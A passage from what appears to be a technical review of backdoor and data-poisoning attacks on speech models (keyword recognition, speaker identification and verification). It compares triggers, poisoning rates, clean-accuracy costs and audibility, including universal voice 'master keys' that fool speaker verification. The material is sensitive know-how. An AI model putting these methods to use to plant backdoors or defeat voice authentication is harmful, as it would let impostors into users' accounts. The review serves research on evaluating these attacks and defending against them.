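Choosing the hardest recordings helped most when few recordings were poisoned. The best result at a low rate was 99.3% attack success with 1.5% of recordings poisoned, but ten more runs with different random seeds averaged 71.7%, with a standard deviation of 28.3 points. With 10% poisoned, the average was 93.5% and the standard deviation 4.4 points. The abstract describes these poisoning rates as shares of the training data, but the body of the paper counts only eligible recordings. For the clean-label attack, those are the recordings of "deactivate", so the poisoned share of the whole training set was smaller.

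The paper reports clean performance only as a range. Unpoisoned models got between 0.27% and 1.5% of the items wrong, and the poisoned models stayed within that range, including those from label-flipping attacks, even when half of the "activate" recordings had the wrong label. Their clean accuracy was therefore at least 98.5%, but the range could hide a loss of up to 1.2 points. The error rate is also averaged over all three items, which would dilute any loss of accuracy on the action alone.

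This range is too wide to show whether poisoning the hardest recordings does extra damage. It might, since poisoning the noisiest recordings did extra damage in the *Ouroboros* experiments. But the strongest attack in those experiments did not poison the noisiest recordings, so the best choice of recordings depends on the task and the method.

### Whether stronger clean-label attacks cost more

Huang, Yao and colleagues (*DRL-CLBA*, 2026) report clean accuracy for a much wider set of clean-label attacks. They tested six methods on four networks and seven datasets, covering keyword recognition, emotion recognition and the identification of 50 speakers. The poisoning rate was 0.8%, but the paper leaves unclear whether this is a share of the whole training set or of the target class. They added the poisoned recordings, correctly labelled, to the originals, so the training set lost no correct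 examples.

In their own method, a program learns by trial and error to alter recordings of the target class until a network represents them almost as it does triggered recordings from another class. Averaged over all 28 pairings of network and dataset, the six methods compare as follows:

| Method | Average attack success | Average change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ultrasonic tone | 32.8% | −0.35 points |
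| Single-frequency tone | 41.5% | −0.65 |
| CBA, adapted from images | 53.2% | −0.33 |
| CSSBA, with a trigger hidden in each recording | 65.5% | −0.32 |
| TUAPBA, which weakens the recording's own features | 76.9% | −0.36 |
| DRL-CLBA | 86.5% | +0.10 |

Attack success rose from 33% to 87% without any increase in the loss of clean accuracy. The individual results are noisy, with changes between −4.9 and +2.3 points, so most of these averages could be due to chance. But if a stronger backdoor itself substantially reduced clean accuracy, the reduction should have appeared in the lower rows.

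Another experiment in *DRL-CLBA* shows that correct labels don't guarantee good clean accuracy. In the standard method, the program loses reward for changing a recording too much. Removing that penalty on a 35-word task lowered average clean accuracy across the four networks from 94.0% to 90.5% and raised attack success by only 0.6 points. Each network lost between 2.8 and 4.5 points of clean accuracy.

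If the 35 words were equally common, the target word would make up only 2.9% of the test set, so an average loss of 3.6 points must include errors on other words. This probably happened because the heavily altered recordings of the target word resembled other words in the network's internal representation. Although a listener would consider the labels correct, the network would learn to give the target label to sounds typical of other words.

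The paper reports that clean accuracy was typically above 80% at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 2%, and that the attack had minimal impact. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the unpoisoned networks scored above 93% on the same task.

Lan and colleagues' clean-label attack is still the best evidence on the effect of losing correct examples. Clean accuracy dropped sharply only once the model had almost no ordinary examples of the target word left. The number of clean examples remaining in each class may therefore matter more than the overall poisoning rate.

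### Experiments that would separate the causes

None of these studies changes one cause at a time. A direct test could start from a keyword dataset like that of Xin and colleagues and train the same network on five versions of it:

| Training set | What it measures |
|---|---|
| The original recordings | Baseline accuracy |
| The originals with 1,000 recordings deleted | Loss of correct examples |
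| The originals plus 1,000 exact copies labelled "stop" | Wrong labels without a trigger |
| The originals plus 1,000 triggered copies with correct labels | The altered sound without wrong labels |
| The originals plus 1,000 triggered copies labelled "stop" | A backdoor that removes no correct examples |

If wrong labels do the most harm when the network can't detect a trigger, exact copies labelled "stop" should reduce accuracy more than triggered copies with the same label. Researchers could then repeat the backdoor test with triggers that vary in how closely they resemble ordinary speech. For a trigger that slows speech down, they should also report accuracy separately for naturally slow speakers.

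The number of training runs this takes would depend on the network. Given the variation that Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues measured, estimating a difference to within 0.3 points (a 95% range) would take about 11 runs per dataset version with their convolutional network, but about 170 with their recurrent one.

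## How triggers compare across model architectures, and what they do to the sound

Xiong and colleagues' comparison of the seven attacks at a 5% poisoning rate also shows how much an attack depends on its trigger and how much on the model. They tested every trigger on three architectures and two datasets (251 speakers each from LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1), for a total of 42 backdoored models.

Three of the triggers are padding, slower playback and pitch masking, which raises the pitch and adds a short high-pitched sound. A fourth makes the loudness rise and fall regularly. The other three change the phase, or timing, of the sound's frequencies. The fixed-phase trigger sets some low frequencies to the same phase in every recording, and the copied-phase trigger takes the phase of the high frequencies from a reference recording.

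The last trigger, GDBACK, is Xiong and colleagues' own. It is an all-pass filter, which delays each frequency by a different amount and leaves its loudness unchanged. If a recording has phase φ(ω) at frequency ω, the filtered version has phase φ(ω) + θ(ω), and that frequency arrives late by

$$\tau(\omega) = -\frac{d\theta}{d\omega}$$

At the settings used, the trigger delays frequencies near 4 kHz by about 12 milliseconds and the lowest frequencies by about 0.1 milliseconds. It adds the same phase shift to each recording's original phase, whereas the two older phase triggers overwrite the original.

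The backdoored ECAPA-TDNN model responded to the filter's change in phase rather than its change in loudness. With only the phase change applied, the model assigned 99.8% of 1,000 recordings to the target speaker, compared with 0.3% with only the loudness change, which is about the same as with no trigger. Moving the centre of the filter by 500 Hz cut attack success from 98.7% to about 1%, so ordinary speech is unlikely to activate such a backdoor by accident.

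Each cell below gives clean accuracy, then attack success, in per cent.

| Trigger | ECAPA-TDNN, LibriSpeech | x-vector, LibriSpeech | RawNet3, LibriSpeech | ECAPA-TDNN, VoxCeleb1 | x-vector, VoxCeleb1 | RawNet3, VoxCeleb1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No poisoning | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 75.1 | 76.7 | 80.4 |
| Padding | 96.8 / 83.0 | 98.9 / 72.2 | 99.1 / 25.6 | 71.5 / 70.8 | 73.7 / 76.2 | 79.4 / 64.1 |
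| Pitch masking | 98.5 / 100.0 | 99.6 / 100.0 | 99.5 / 100.0 | 75.8 / 99.9 | 75.8 / 99.8 | 81.9 / 100.0 |
| Slower playback | 98.9 / 99.9 | 99.8 / 99.6 | 99.3 / 92.6 | 73.7 / 99.7 | 76.7 / 99.3 | 79.9 / 96.0 |
| Varying loudness | 97.6 / 97.8 | 99.6 / 84.5 | 99.5 / 61.3 | 74.7 / 91.7 | 73.3 / 81.6 | 79.6 / 84.6 |
| Fixed phase | 98.6 / 99.1 | 99.6 / 96.8 | 99.7 / 91.3 | 72.9 / 95.1 | 75.4 / 95.8 | 80.0 / 65.3 |
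| Copied phase | 98.6 / 73.9 | 99.3 / 87.7 | 99.4 / 77.3 | 67.2 / 59.4 | 72.2 / 62.5 | 79.8 / 95.7 |
| All-pass filter | 98.9 / 99.7 | 99.6 / 98.7 | 99.3 / 94.9 | 74.2 / 94.7 | 78.3 / 97.8 | 81.4 / 96.2 |

Attack success varies more with the trigger than with the architecture. It ranges from 65% with padding to 99.9% with pitch masking when averaged over the six models, but only from 82% on RawNet3 to 90% on ECAPA-TDNN when averaged over triggers and datasets.

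Architecture matters much less for strong triggers than for weak ones. Pitch masking exceeded 99.8% attack success on every model, and success varied across models by 5 percentage points for the filter and 7 for slower playback. For the other four triggers, it varied by 34 to 57 points. Padding had the widest range. On LibriSpeech alone, its success rate fell from 82.97% on ECAPA-TDNN to 25.56% on RawNet3.

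The filter's attack success was above 94% in every setting. Its clean accuracy ranged from 0.85 points below the unpoisoned model, on ECAPA-TDNN with VoxCeleb1, to 1.54 points above it, on the x-vector model. Models poisoned with pitch masking, the strongest trigger, had higher clean accuracy than the unpoisoned model in five of the six settings.

Xiong and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate for their filter trigger. Below 5%, the attack was weaker on several of the models. Raising the rate above 5% added little to attack success, so an attacker using this trigger would have little reason to go higher. Clean accuracy showed no systematic fall above 5%.

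### Raw waveforms and spectra

RawNet3 takes the raw waveform as input, while ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network take spectra. On LibriSpeech, the seven triggers averaged 78% attack success on RawNet3, against 93% on ECAPA-TDNN and 91% on the x-vector network. On VoxCeleb1 the gap almost disappeared, with averages of 86%, 87% and 88% in the same order. The LibriSpeech gap therefore probably doesn't reflect a general resistance to backdoors in models that use waveforms.

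Phase triggers did not usually work best on RawNet3, even though its waveform input contains all the phase information and a spectrum of loudness values discards it. In six comparisons (three phase triggers on two datasets), RawNet3 had the highest attack success once, with the copied-phase trigger on VoxCeleb1, and the lowest three times.

The phase triggers probably affect the other two models because those models compute a new spectrum every few milliseconds. A 12-millisecond delay can move part of a sound from one spectrum into the next, where it appears as a change in loudness.

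On RawNet3, which takes waveforms as input, the trigger that makes the volume swell and fade did worst with LibriSpeech and came second of three with VoxCeleb1. The table therefore also doesn't support the guess that such a model would detect this trigger more easily.

Padding and slower playback each did worst on RawNet3 with both datasets. RawNet3 might instead be less sensitive to brief triggers, which would explain the result for padding, since it changes less than 0.04 seconds of the recording, but not the result for slower playback, which changes the whole recording.

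Kamel and colleagues report a similar ordering in their survey, where a voice-conversion trigger worked less well on RawNet3 than on x-vectors. Even if the ordering were reliable, it would be hard to attribute to waveform input, because RawNet3 is the only waveform model in the comparison and differs from the other two in many other ways.

On VoxCeleb1, the seven attacks lowered RawNet3's clean accuracy by an average of 0.1 points, compared with 2.2 for ECAPA-TDNN and 1.7 for the x-vector network. On LibriSpeech, all seven backdoored RawNet3 models had higher clean accuracy than the unpoisoned one, so that baseline was probably slightly low by chance.

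### Modulation triggers

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation-Based Backdoors*, introduced the varying-loudness trigger that Xiong and colleagues later tested, and another that imposes a slow, regular variation in frequency. They also used LibriSpeech and VoxCeleb1 and a poisoning rate of 5%, and they added a fourth architecture, the older d-vector network. Their averages over the eight pairings of model and dataset are:

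| Trigger | Average attack success | Average loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Varying frequency | 98.3% | 0.8 points |
| Everyday sounds (DABA) | 98.1% | 1.3 |
| Varying loudness | 96.1% | 0.6 |
| Slower playback | 96.0% | 0.8 |
| Ultrasonic tone | 95.7% | 1.1 |
| Fixed phase | 77.7% | 1.4 |

The weakest attack again lowered clean accuracy the most. More unusually, all 48 backdoored models, six in each of eight pairings, scored below their unpoisoned counterparts, by an average of 1.0 points. If poisoning made no difference, this would happen by chance about once in six million tries. Poisoning most likely lowered clean accuracy by about a point, unless Cai and colleagues took more care with the unpoisoned models than with the rest.

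Xiong and colleagues' results look quite different. Of their 42 backdoored models, 18 scored above the unpoisoned one, and the unpoisoned model was never the best in its column. The average loss was 0.7 points, nearly all of it on VoxCeleb1.

The two papers also disagree about the poisoning rate. Cai and colleagues varied it from 1% to 7% on LibriSpeech and found that attack success rose steadily while clean accuracy fell slightly, which they call a trade-off. They also say that their own triggers lowered clean accuracy by no more than 1.5 points, but their table shows losses of 1.58 points on the d-vector network and 1.84 on ECAPA-TDNN.

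The varying-frequency trigger worked better on RawNet3, which takes raw waveforms as input, than on any of the three other architectures, with attack success rates of 99.2% on LibriSpeech and 98.9% on VoxCeleb1.

### Emotional tone as a trigger

In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) used the emotion in a speaker's voice as the trigger, which requires no processing of the sound. They took collections in which actors speak with labelled emotions, chose one emotion, and relabelled recordings of that emotion as coming from the target speaker. If they chose sadness, anyone who then spoke in a sad voice would be identified as the target.

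The experiments used three architectures of different sizes. The ranges below cover the five trigger emotions on English speech from ten speakers, with a 10% poisoning rate and a male target. Each result is an average of three training runs.

| Architecture | Parameters | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| x-vector | 4.6 million | 52.4% to 70.7% |
| ResNet | 15.4 million | 77.6% to 93.8% |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 20.4 million | 82.0% to 94.0% |

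Schoof and colleagues suggest that more complex networks learn the backdoor better because they pick up subtle differences in speech better. That is plausible when the trigger is emotion, which each speaker expresses differently, but it doesn't extend to other triggers. In Xiong and colleagues' table, ECAPA-TDNN had higher attack success than the x-vector network in 8 of 14 comparisons and lower in the other 6.

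Dataset size affected attack success more than the choice of network did. On a dataset of only 1,440 spoken recordings, attack success was much lower on all three architectures, and in some cases zero at a poisoning rate of 5%.

On Mandarin speech, ECAPA-TDNN reached the highest attack success in the study (98.9%), with a clean accuracy of 99.9%. Schoof and colleagues write in the published paper that clean accuracy "dropped slightly" when they raised the poisoning rate from 5% to 10%. In the preprint, they had called the attack's effect on clean accuracy negligible.

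The main harm to the model's owner, which neither description captures, is that the system can misidentify real users who sound sad. Schoof and colleagues split their test recordings into a clean set and a poisoned set, with recordings that carry the trigger emotion in the poisoned set. When the system takes a sad-sounding user for someone else, the error therefore counts as a successful attack and doesn't affect clean accuracy.

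### Comparing results between papers

Several of these papers tested the same triggers on the same architectures and datasets but often got very different results. Each pair of numbers below gives attack success on LibriSpeech, then on VoxCeleb1.

| Trigger | Source | Poisoning rate | RawNet3 | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | *Evil Operation* | 10% | 99.7% / 99.4% | 99.6% / 99.9% |
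| Padding | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 25.6% / 64.1% | 83.0% / 70.8% |
| Slower playback | Ye and colleagues | 0.6% | 98.9% / 99.4% | 99.6% / 99.3% |
| Slower playback | Cai and colleagues | 5% | 94.3% / 95.6% | 93.8% / 98.3% |
| Slower playback | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 92.6% / 96.0% | 99.9% / 99.7% |
| Varying loudness | Cai and colleagues | 5% | 96.6% / 96.4% | 95.8% / 95.1% |
| Varying loudness | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 61.3% / 84.6% | 97.8% / 91.7% |
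| Fixed phase | *Evil Operation* | 10% | 99.3% / 99.1% | 99.5% / 98.7% |
| Fixed phase | Ye and colleagues | 0.6% | 88.3% / 82.7% | 82.4% / 69.7% |
| Fixed phase | Cai and colleagues | 5% | 82.6% / 81.3% | 65.8% / 63.2% |
| Fixed phase | Xiong and colleagues | 5% | 91.3% / 65.3% | 99.1% / 95.1% |

Ye and colleagues and Cai and colleagues both found that the fixed-phase trigger worked better on RawNet3 than on ECAPA-TDNN, but Xiong and colleagues found the opposite. These results don't show which architecture is more vulnerable to the trigger.

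The poisoning rate doesn't explain why the studies' results differ. With the slower-playback trigger, Ye and colleagues had higher attack success on RawNet3 at a poisoning rate of 0.6% than the other two teams had at 5%. Cai and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues used the same poisoning rate and settings for the varying-loudness trigger, but their results on RawNet3 with LibriSpeech differ by 35 points.

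Padding is a similar case. Attack success on LibriSpeech was 99.7% in one study and 25.6% in the other, which used half the poisoning rate. Both teams used padding of the same length, and the lower rate should not explain the gap, because *Evil Operation* found little change between rates of 2% and 10% once the attack was working.

Small differences in how each team prepared the audio may be the cause. Xiong and colleagues kept the original length of each recording when they added the padding. *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* points out that triggers at the end of a recording also depend on how the developer slices the audio for training. If the slice leaves out the end, the trigger is lost but the wrong label remains. That could lower attack success on every architecture, though it wouldn't explain why RawNet3 was affected most.

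Xiong and colleagues' unpoisoned models also performed much worse on VoxCeleb1 than other teams' models. Their ECAPA-TDNN network had a clean accuracy of 75.1%, against 94.5% for Ye and colleagues and 96.8% for Cai and colleagues. Xiong and colleagues' task should have been easier, because they used only 251 of the collection's 1,251 speakers. Their low accuracy makes it more likely that poor training partly explains the link between weak triggers and lost clean accuracy in their results.

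Triggers also tend to do better in the papers that introduce them. Padding, slower playback and varying loudness all had higher attack success on RawNet3 in those papers than in Xiong and colleagues' tests. Xiong and colleagues' results for their own filter may be favorable for the same reason, and no other team in the table has tested it. They chose its settings after trying several on ECAPA-TDNN with LibriSpeech, but ran each rival trigger at a single setting.

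Comparisons within one paper are safer than comparisons across papers, because one team trained every model the same way. Even so, differences between architectures may apply only to that team's version of each one. This caution applies to the differences between self-supervised encoders in emotion recognition and between convolutional and recurrent keyword networks.

### The price in sound quality

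Clean accuracy may be the wrong measure of what an attacker gives up for a stronger backdoor. An attacker can often strengthen a backdoor by making the trigger more obvious, but clean accuracy doesn't reflect how obvious the trigger is, because researchers measure it on recordings without the trigger. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* describes this tradeoff for added sounds, where a louder trigger succeeds more often but is less stealthy.

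*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* tests one model, trained on clicks of varying volume, with clicks at three fixed volumes. Attack success was 84.8% with the quietest click and 93.3% with the loudest. Clean accuracy stayed at about 92.1%, since playing a louder click doesn't alter the model.

Cai and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied the strength of their loudness modulation. Across the four architectures, attack success on LibriSpeech was between 83% and 89% with the weakest modulation and between 96% and 99% with the strongest. They warn that too much modulation distorts the speech.

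Xiong and colleagues measured sound quality with UTMOS, a neural network that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. The table lists the UTMOS scores beside each trigger's average attack success over the six models.

| Trigger | Predicted quality (UTMOS) | Share of recordings scoring above 3 | Average attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.08 | 99.4% | – |
| All-pass filter | 4.03 | 99.0% | 97.0% |
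| Padding | 3.99 | 99.2% | 65.3% |
| Copied phase | 3.98 | 98.4% | 76.1% |
| Fixed phase | 3.92 | 97.8% | 90.6% |
| Varying loudness | 3.64 | 94.7% | 83.6% |
| Slower playback | 3.53 | 86.3% | 97.9% |
| Pitch masking | 1.29 | 0% | 99.9% |

Among the six older triggers, attack success rises almost steadily as quality falls. Pitch masking barely reduces clean accuracy, but it lowers the predicted quality from 4.08 to 1.29. It also ranked last on two other predictors, although their scores for it differed, at 1.85 and 3.14. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* describes the same kind of trigger as degrading speech only slightly.

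The filter is the exception, with a score of 4.03 and 97% attack success. If other teams can reproduce that result, an attack can be strong without sounding bad, as long as it makes a change that the model can detect but that hardly affects what people hear.

Results from keyword recognition are also evidence against a fixed trade-off between sound quality and attack success. *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks* compared eight triggers on four networks in a task with ten target keywords. Four triggers added noise or a pattern to the recording, and averaged 94.7% attack success with a 2.7-point change in clean accuracy. The other four altered the pitch, voice or rhythm of the speech, and averaged 99.9% with a 0.6-point change. The paper attributes the first group's poorer results on both measures to damaged speech quality. The comparison is uneven, though, because the paper reports each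 trigger at the number of poisoned recordings that gave its best attack success.

An attacker can also use a better-sounding trigger by poisoning more of the training data. In their main tests, Ye and colleagues poisoned 0.6% of the training recordings for simple slowing and 2% for slowing that kept the original pitch. With the pitch kept, 913 recordings scored above 3 on UTMOS, compared with 751 for simple slowing and 974 for unaltered speech.

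Predicted quality doesn't measure how suspicious a recording sounds to listeners. Cai and colleagues asked 30 volunteers to judge whether five recordings from each attack sounded natural. The volunteers said yes 96.6% of the time when the trigger varied loudness and 90.6% when it varied frequency. But only 371 of 500 recordings with the frequency trigger scored above 3 on UTMOS, compared with 483 of 500 unaltered recordings. Xiong and colleagues relied on predictors like UTMOS, so it is still unknown whether listeners would notice their filter.

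A trigger can be plainly audible and still attract no attention. Yun, Ronen and Sharif (2026) used inconspicuous sounds, such as a siren in the background, in *Backdooring Acoustic Foundation Models for Physically Realizable Triggers*. The sad voice in Schoof and colleagues' experiments would lose no sound quality, because it is an ordinary recording of a person speaking. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) makes a particular person's voice the trigger for a transcription model. The attacker adds nothing to the sound, yet word error rate on ordinary speech still rose. A trigger that preserves sound quality can therefore still harm ordinary performance, so the two need separate measurements.

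### Playback through a loudspeaker

A trigger that works in a digital file may fail when played aloud, because loudspeakers, microphones and echoes change the sound. A filter that works only through timing might seem especially fragile, so Xiong and colleagues tested this by playing 200 triggered LibriSpeech recordings per model from a smartphone in an ordinary room and recording them with a computer one metre away.

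| Architecture | Attack success, digital file | Attack success, after playback |
|---|---|---|
| ECAPA-TDNN | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| x-vector | 98.5% | 99.0% |
| RawNet3 | 96.0% | 78.0% |

The gain on the x-vector network amounts to one recording. The drop on RawNet3 is far too large to be chance. RawNet3's use of the raw waveform may explain the drop here, because a room disturbs the fine timing of a waveform more than the overall shape of a spectrum. This is a guess, since it is based on only one trigger and one waveform model.

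Other triggers also worked after playback. Ye and colleagues reached 90% attack success on both RawNet3 and ECAPA-TDNN with slowed speech in a conference room, after adding simulated echoes and noise during training. Cai and colleagues averaged 83% with varying frequency and 81% with varying loudness across four architectures, at the volume of normal conversation. The rooms, equipment and training differed too much for these figures to rank the triggers.

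All three teams report only attack success for playback, so it is unknown how well their models handled ordinary speech in the same room. They may have handled it poorly, because in Xiong and colleagues' simulations, echoes lowered the ECAPA-TDNN model's clean accuracy much more than its attack success, as loud background music did. When the time sound took to die away rose from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, clean accuracy fell from 83.2% to 40.2% and attack success from 96.2% to 82.0%. An unpoisoned model might have lost just as much clean accuracy, but the team did not report testing one with echoes.

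## Speaker verification, where the target is unknown during training

In speaker identification, the attacker's target label is the name of someone in the training data. Speaker verification has no such label for the victim, who usually enrols only after training. The system averages the embeddings of the victim's enrolment recordings and compares new voices with that average.

To pass as the victim, an attacker needs triggered speech whose embedding lies close to the average of the victim's enrollment embeddings, which didn't exist during training. The attacker can try to make the trigger match every speaker, or can tie it to training speakers who happen to sound like the victim. There is a geometric reason to expect the first approach to make ordinary verification less accurate.

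### How a shared trigger pulls voices together

Training for verification places recordings of one speaker close together and recordings of different speakers far apart. Many systems do this by comparing each recording with every speaker's centroid, the average embedding of that speaker's recordings. Suppose the attacker adds recordings of the same trigger to every speaker's material, so that they make up a share ρ of it. If *cₖ* is the centroid of speaker *k*'s ordinary recordings and *p* is the trigger's embedding, the centroid moves to

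$$c_k^* = (1-\rho)\,c_k + \rho\,p$$

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MasterKey*, call this the drifted centroid. Subtracting one speaker's drifted centroid from another's gives

$$c_1^* - c_2^* = (1-\rho)(c_1 - c_2)$$

At ρ = 15%, all the centroids are 15% closer together. Training then pulls each speaker's ordinary recordings towards these closer centroids, unless it can move the speakers apart again.

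A second calculation shows how much crowding a universal trigger requires once training is over. Suppose every embedding has length 1 and the system accepts a voice when its cosine similarity to the enrolled one (the cosine of the angle between them) is above a threshold τ. If one trigger passes for all *K* enrolled speakers, then

$$\text{average similarity between different speakers} \;\ge\; \frac{K\tau^2 - 1}{K-1} \;\approx\; \tau^2$$

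Every enrolled voice must have a component of at least τ in the trigger's direction. These components add at least τ² to the similarity between any two speakers, and with many speakers the remaining components can't cancel this on average. At a threshold of 0.75, the average similarity between different people must therefore be at least about 0.56. If it was 0.1 before the attack, the gap between a typical impostor's score and the threshold shrinks from 0.65 to about 0.19 or less, and more impostors will pass by chance.

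However, τ² is always smaller than τ, so the typical impostor still fails. A universal trigger makes the speakers harder to separate, but some separation can remain.

### One trigger for each group of speakers

*Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification* was the first study to address the missing target label, and it uses several triggers instead of one. The attacker runs the training speakers' recordings through an existing clean model, averages each speaker's embeddings, and groups speakers with similar voices. Each group gets its own trigger, a faint noise at a single frequency. A newly enrolled user will probably resemble one of the groups, so the attacker plays all the triggers in turn and succeeds if any is accepted.

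The main experiments used 20 groups, a poisoning rate of 15% and triggers 45 decibels below the loudest speech. The data came from TIMIT, a clean collection of 630 people reading ten sentences each, and from 500 VoxCeleb speakers. Each cell below shows the equal error rate on ordinary speech, then attack success, both in per cent.

| Model and dataset | No poisoning | One trigger for everybody | One trigger per group |
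|---|---|---|---|
| d-vector, TIMIT | 4.3 / 2.5 | 7.7 / 0.0 | 5.3 / 63.5 |
| d-vector, VoxCeleb | 12.0 / 4.0 | 21.1 / 99.5 | 13.0 / 52.0 |
| x-vector, TIMIT | 3.1 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 0.0 | 4.0 / 47.3 |
| x-vector, VoxCeleb | 11.3 / 0.8 | 19.7 / 2.5 | 15.7 / 45.0 |

The shared trigger worked in one case out of four, where it nearly doubled the equal error rate. On the x-vector network with VoxCeleb, it raised the rate almost as much, but the attack still failed. Grouped triggers did much less harm. The paper describes their equal error rate as "on par" with the clean model's, which is too favorable for the last row, where the rate rose by 4.4 points. The x-vector network was the harder of the two to attack, and on VoxCeleb the grouped triggers also harmed its accuracy more than the other network's.

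The paper then varies three settings on TIMIT and presents the results only as graphs. More groups generally raised attack success without significantly changing the equal error rate, and louder triggers had the same effect. A higher poisoning rate raised both attack success and the equal error rate, which the paper calls a trade-off.

Adding groups probably does so little harm because the voices in a small group are already close together, so a trigger can match them all without moving them far. But adding groups also gives the attacker more attempts. On VoxCeleb, 52% of victims matched at least one of the 20 triggers. If each of those victims matched exactly one, a single randomly chosen trigger would succeed only 2.6% of the time. A system that locks the account after three failures would stop most of these attacks.

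### Triggers meant to match anyone

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2023) used the attacker's own unaltered voice as the trigger in *A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network*, first presented at Interspeech in 2022. They assumed that the attacker controls training, and tested two ways of training a d-vector network to accept that voice as anyone's.

The first method replaces some recordings of other speakers with recordings of the attacker, which shifts the centroids. The second method computes the centroids from genuine recordings only and adds a separate reward for placing the attacker's voice close to them. The ranges cover three ways of choosing the attacker's recordings.

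| Method | Equal error rate, TIMIT | Attack success, TIMIT | Equal error rate, VoxCeleb | Attack success, VoxCeleb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's voice inside the centroids | 5.6% | 10–36% | 14.9–15.8% | 16–22% |
| Genuine centroids, separate reward | 4.5–4.8% | 88–92% | 13.9–14.4% | 75–87% |

The much stronger attack did less damage to clean accuracy on both datasets, which is consistent with the formula for the drifted centroid. Within the second method, though, Zhao and colleagues found that raising the poisoning rate from 1% towards 25% increased both attack success and the equal error rate. The gap between either method and a clean model is less certain, because their figures for unpoisoned models (4.3% and 12.0%) are identical to those in the earlier grouping study, which trained on half as many VoxCeleb speakers.

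In *MasterKey*, the attacker can poison the training data but can't otherwise interfere with training. Guo and colleagues used a substitute model to compute a centroid for each available speaker, then found the embedding with the smallest average distance to these centroids. They synthesised speech in the corresponding voice and added it to each speaker's recordings, 15 seconds for every 100 seconds of ordinary audio.

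They fine-tuned six pretrained models on the result, using two training losses. One compares recordings with centroids, and the other trains the model to identify the speaker. The table gives the equal error rate, then attack success, both in per cent.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Poisoned, centroid loss | Poisoned, naming loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 4.8 / 0 | 5.7 / 100 | 10.6 / 100 |
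| VGG-M | 9.4 / 52.2 | 8.5 / 87.5 | 11.2 / 100 |
| ECAPA-TDNN | 5.6 / 64.1 | 9.6 / 79.6 | 12.4 / 70.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 6.4 / 4.7 | 8.7 / 78.3 | 9.3 / 75.5 |
| AERT | 11.3 / 0 | 7.5 / 77.8 | 16.6 / 72.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 7.8 / 0 | 6.8 / 72.4 | 9.1 / 74.1 |

The abstract's main result, 100% attack success at a 15% poisoning rate, holds for three of these 12 poisoned models. Attack success on the other nine ranges from 71% to 88%. The study's total of 16,430 attacked speakers counts the same 310 people once for each of the 53 poisoned models in which they were enrolled.

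Attack success averaged about 82% with either loss. The average equal error rate was 7.5% before fine-tuning and rose to 7.8% with the centroid loss and 11.5% with the naming loss. The naming loss may raise the error rate more because the same voice is labeled with every speaker's name, so no single prediction can match all of its labels.

The experiment can't confirm this, because Guo and colleagues did not fine-tune the models on unpoisoned data for comparison. Three models had a lower equal error rate after poisoning with the centroid loss than before, so the extra training probably helped them and hid some of the damage. The naming loss might have raised the rate even without any poison. Some of the differences may also be ordinary variation, since the D-Vector model's equal error rate ranged from 5.6% to 6.9% when the team changed only the sentence spoken in the trigger.

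At lower poisoning rates, the team tested four of the six models. They reported attack success and how similar the trigger was to the enrolled speakers, but not the equal error rate. Attack success on the D-Vector model fell to zero at rates below 9%, so the abstract's figure of about 50% at a 3% rate doesn't apply to that model. On VGG-M, attack success varied between 43% and 87.5%. On ResNet-50 and AERT, it started near 80% and was still around 40% at a 1% rate. Without equal error rates for these models, readers can't tell whether the weaker attacks did less damage.

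The result for VGG-M is even harder to interpret, because that model accepted the trigger for 52.2% of speakers before any poisoning. At low rates, the backdoor may have added nothing, since a voice close to the average can resemble many speakers without poisoned data.

The attack's success also depends on how many speakers' data the attacker can poison. In a separate test with 921 victims, the attacker gained access to 201 accounts by poisoning data from 100 speakers, 862 with data from 300, and all of them with data from 400.

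### Aiming at a training speaker who sounds like the victim

*Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* reports that the grouping method failed on VoxCeleb2. The paper then uses the smallest possible group, pairing one enrolled victim with the training speaker whose voice is most similar. The attacker relabels speech containing clicks as that training speaker, as in an identification attack, and hopes that triggered speech will also be close enough to the victim's to be accepted.

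Each click lasts 0.22 seconds and appears at a random point in the recording. For each trigger in the 20-target attack, the team chose 250 speakers and poisoned a fifth of their recordings. In identification, attack success varied by click from 53% to 93%. With 50 targets and clicks of varying volume, it ranged from 46% to 95%, even though the model almost never confused one click with another. The team suggests that the network treats the weaker clicks as noise when it has many to learn.

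For verification, they first reused the model with 20 fixed targets and looked for the enrolled speaker most similar to each target. They then trained another model using the 20 closest pairs they found.

| Verification attack | Similarity of target and victim | Attack success | Equal error rate (2.38% without poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed targets | 0.33 to 0.73 | mostly below 20% | 2.61% |
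| 20 closest pairs | 0.75 to 0.98 | above 90% for several pairs over 0.80 | 2.55% |

Attack success rose strongly with similarity, although some attacks failed even on very similar pairs, perhaps because their clicks were weak. The equal error rate hardly changed and was slightly lower in the attack that worked better. On two other lists of test pairs, the rate rose by less than 0.3 points.

This attack doesn't require unrelated voices to share a trigger, so it avoids the geometric penalty. However, it can reach few people because the closest training voice for most enrolled speakers has a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70, where success drops considerably. The team also had to find the best pairs by comparing the training speakers with the victims' voices, which an attacker might not have.

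### How the acceptance threshold links the two measures

In identification, the model picks the highest-scoring speaker, so clean accuracy and attack success can be calculated directly from its answers. In verification, the owner can move the acceptance threshold, which changes both how often genuine users are accepted and how often attacks succeed, without retraining the model.

Suppose a poisoned system gives these similarity scores to ten attempts of each kind:

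- genuine users: 0.48, 0.55, 0.61, 0.64, 0.68, 0.72, 0.75, 0.79, 0.83, 0.88
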